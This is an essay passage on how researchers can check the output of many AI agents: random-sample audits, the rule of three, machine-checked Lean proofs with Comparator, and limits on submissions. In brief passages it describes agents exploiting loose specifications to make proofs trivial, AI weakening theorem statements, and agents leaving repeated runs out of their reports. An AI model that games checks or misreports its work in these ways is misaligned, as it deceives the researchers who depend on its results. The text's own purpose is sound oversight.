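A result easily meets that standard if many later runs will use it. So does the main result of a paper, since other people may spend months building on it. The threshold is lower when faults are more common. If 20 percent of results on a hard task are wrong, a check is worthwhile when a missed fault would waste more than two and a half hours.

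Software can help sort the work by risk, as Meta's system does, but Newman and colleagues warn that directing reviewers' attention may make them worse at finding faults on their own.

### Auditing the rest by random sample

A researcher who reads only the important results won't know how good the others are, but can estimate this by checking a random sample of them. The researcher should draw the sample after the agents have finished, and should use a random number generator because people tend to pick results that look interesting.

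If a share p of results are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 10 percent and a sample of 30, that chance is about 4 percent. So a researcher who checks 30 results and finds no faults can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below roughly 10 percent, but can't rule out 8 or 9 percent.

After n checks without a fault, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The table gives the exact limits, rounded to whole percentages.

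| Results checked, none of them wrong | Upper limit on the fault rate | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 7.5 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 15 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 25 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 75 hours |

The limit hardly depends on how many results the agents produced, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A researcher learns roughly as much from checking 30 of 3,000 results as from checking 30 of 300. Sampling therefore suits someone with many agents, because the time it takes doesn't have to grow with their output.

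The calculation assumes that the researcher notices every fault in the sample. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 30 is compatible with a fault rate of up to 19 percent, so it makes sense to check the sampled results more slowly than usual.

Checking a sample estimates the fault rate but leaves any faults in the unread results in place. If the agents produced 300 results and two of the 30 sampled are wrong, the best guess is that 18 of the 270 unread results are also wrong. The researcher then has to find them, perhaps by rereading every result of the same type as the two bad ones.

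Sampling works badly for errors that are rare but serious. Suppose one safety test in 200 wrongly reports that a dangerous model is harmless. A sample of 30 tests would include none of these errors 86 percent of the time. The researcher would need to check about 600 tests, which would take 150 hours, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If a single error could do serious harm, someone has to check every result that could contain it.

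An old sample is also weak evidence about a new model or a harder set of tasks. A researcher who checks three random results a day will have a sample of 30 in two working weeks, but should start a new sample after switching the agents to a different kind of work.

### Letting a program check a proof

In mathematics, a program can check an entire argument. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write proofs as code. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated axioms. Unlike a test suite, which tries particular inputs, a Lean proof covers every case in the theorem.

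On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture is about satisfying many constraints at once. Roughly, it states that this can be extremely hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a Lean version, and that a day after the release almost no one had understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If mathematicians had to follow each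 argument before relying on it, reading would delay the use of almost everything in the release.

With a Lean version, mathematicians don't have to read the proof to know that it is correct. They still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether these express what the mathematicians meant. For the Unique Games Conjecture, that includes how the code defines a constraint, an approximate solution and a hard problem.

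Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The post's two-line Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because Lean may then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

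Lean's *Comparator* is a program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. A person writes a file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder for the proof. The agent supplies a second file with the same statement and a full proof. Comparator confirms that the statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. The person still has to trust the first file and the software. The kernel has had a bug that could let a false proof through, but Comparator can also run a second, separately written kernel, so a false proof would have to pass both.

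Agents can exploit anything the person leaves open. If the first file asks for a proof that a conjecture is equivalent to an answer, and lets the agent define the answer as true or false, the agent could define the answer as the conjecture itself. The proof would then be trivial, because every statement is equivalent to itself.

Reading the statement can take far less time than reading the proof, but it isn't always quick. Xena describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At 200 lines an hour, the careful reading speed from the inspection studies, those definitions would take about 28 hours to read and all the code more than 1,250.

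People also make mistakes when they write and check statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote 50 statements in Lean and reviewed them by hand. AI audits then revealed mistakes in 11. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also cites a larger collection of 3,604 statements whose maintainers have accepted 511 corrections.

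An AI model that translates a theorem into Lean may weaken it. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) describes a case in which AI used a weaker definition than the theorem required, and the researchers noticed only because they read the statement carefully. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that translates economics papers into Lean, calls comparing the Lean statement with the original the key bottleneck. Its review page shows the two side by side, along with a translation of the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics by an AI model that hasn't seen the paper. Differences between this translation and the original can show the reader where to look for errors.

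Having a Lean file doesn't mean that a paper's main result has a checked proof, either. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The papers without any Lean code are less certain. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and three of these papers have since been withdrawn because of a sign error.

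*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examined ten earlier proofs, points out that the readable paper and the formal proof serve different purposes. Even when the proof is correct, someone still has to check the readable paper's explanation and its claims about what was new.

### Letting in less work

Reviewers can also refuse some work before reading it. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher reports that OpenClaw, an open-source project for AI agents, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Many changes in a queue that long become too outdated to merge. Pi is one of the projects that automatically close strangers' pull requests, and these submissions take up almost none of its maintainers' time.

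The harm falls mainly on newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49 percent of contributors but made less than 2 percent of commits. A project that shuts them out loses little code at first, but it may lose people who would have become regular contributors. In another study they cite, about 30 percent of people whose pull requests were not accepted said the experience discouraged them from contributing again.

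Most projects with rules on AI are less strict. Of the 118 AI policies that Hora and Robbes found, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 51 percent required people to disclose them.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to limit submissions without excluding newcomers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the new policies to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so authors risk their reputations. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

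Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to appear on screen, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule makes authors spend time on every submission, and it is hard to explain a proof for 20 minutes without understanding it. The rule can also penalise someone who does good work but presents it badly.

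Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit per author. The two previous conferences had about 800 each, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. A limit per author doesn't stop the number of authors from growing, and nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without it. The videos may still save time, since watching all 1,665 would take around 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if they divided the work, far less than reading the papers.

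### Which of these suit experiments on AI systems?

Machine-checked proof has the narrowest use here. Lean can confirm a theorem about an algorithm, but only an experiment can show whether a training method makes a model more honest, because that depends on how the model behaves.

Comparator's division of work carries over better. Before an agent starts, the researcher can write the scoring script, set aside the test data and settle the comparison. A program then confirms that the agent used all three unchanged and counts every run, including failed ones. As with the safety benchmarks, one careful check of these three parts serves many attempts at the same problem. This saves little when each experiment needs its own measure.

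Random sampling has the same limitation. It suits 200 similar training runs, where a fault in one suggests what to look for in the others. With six unrelated experiments, checking a few reveals little about the rest, so the researcher might as well check all six.

Logs, raw plots and reproduction scripts suit almost any experiment, and they require little effort from the researcher because the agent produces them. The log is safer if the software that runs the experiments writes it where the agent can't edit it, since agents have left repeated runs out of their reports.

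A researcher can limit the inflow more easily than a conference can, because the researcher decides how many agents to start. They can also borrow the idea behind the video by trying to explain, before accepting a result and without the agent's help, what the experiment measured, what it compared, and what would have counted as failure. If they can't, the result has to wait until they can. This means fewer results, but a result that nobody can vouch for isn't worth much.

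A researcher can combine these methods. Suppose agents deliver 32 results in a day and the researcher can check properly for four hours. Eight of the results will feed into later runs, so the researcher spends 20 minutes on each. Three more, picked at random from the other 24, also get 20 minutes each, for a total of three hours and 40 minutes. The remaining 21 are labeled unread. If one of them later becomes the basis for another run or goes into the paper, the researcher checks it then.
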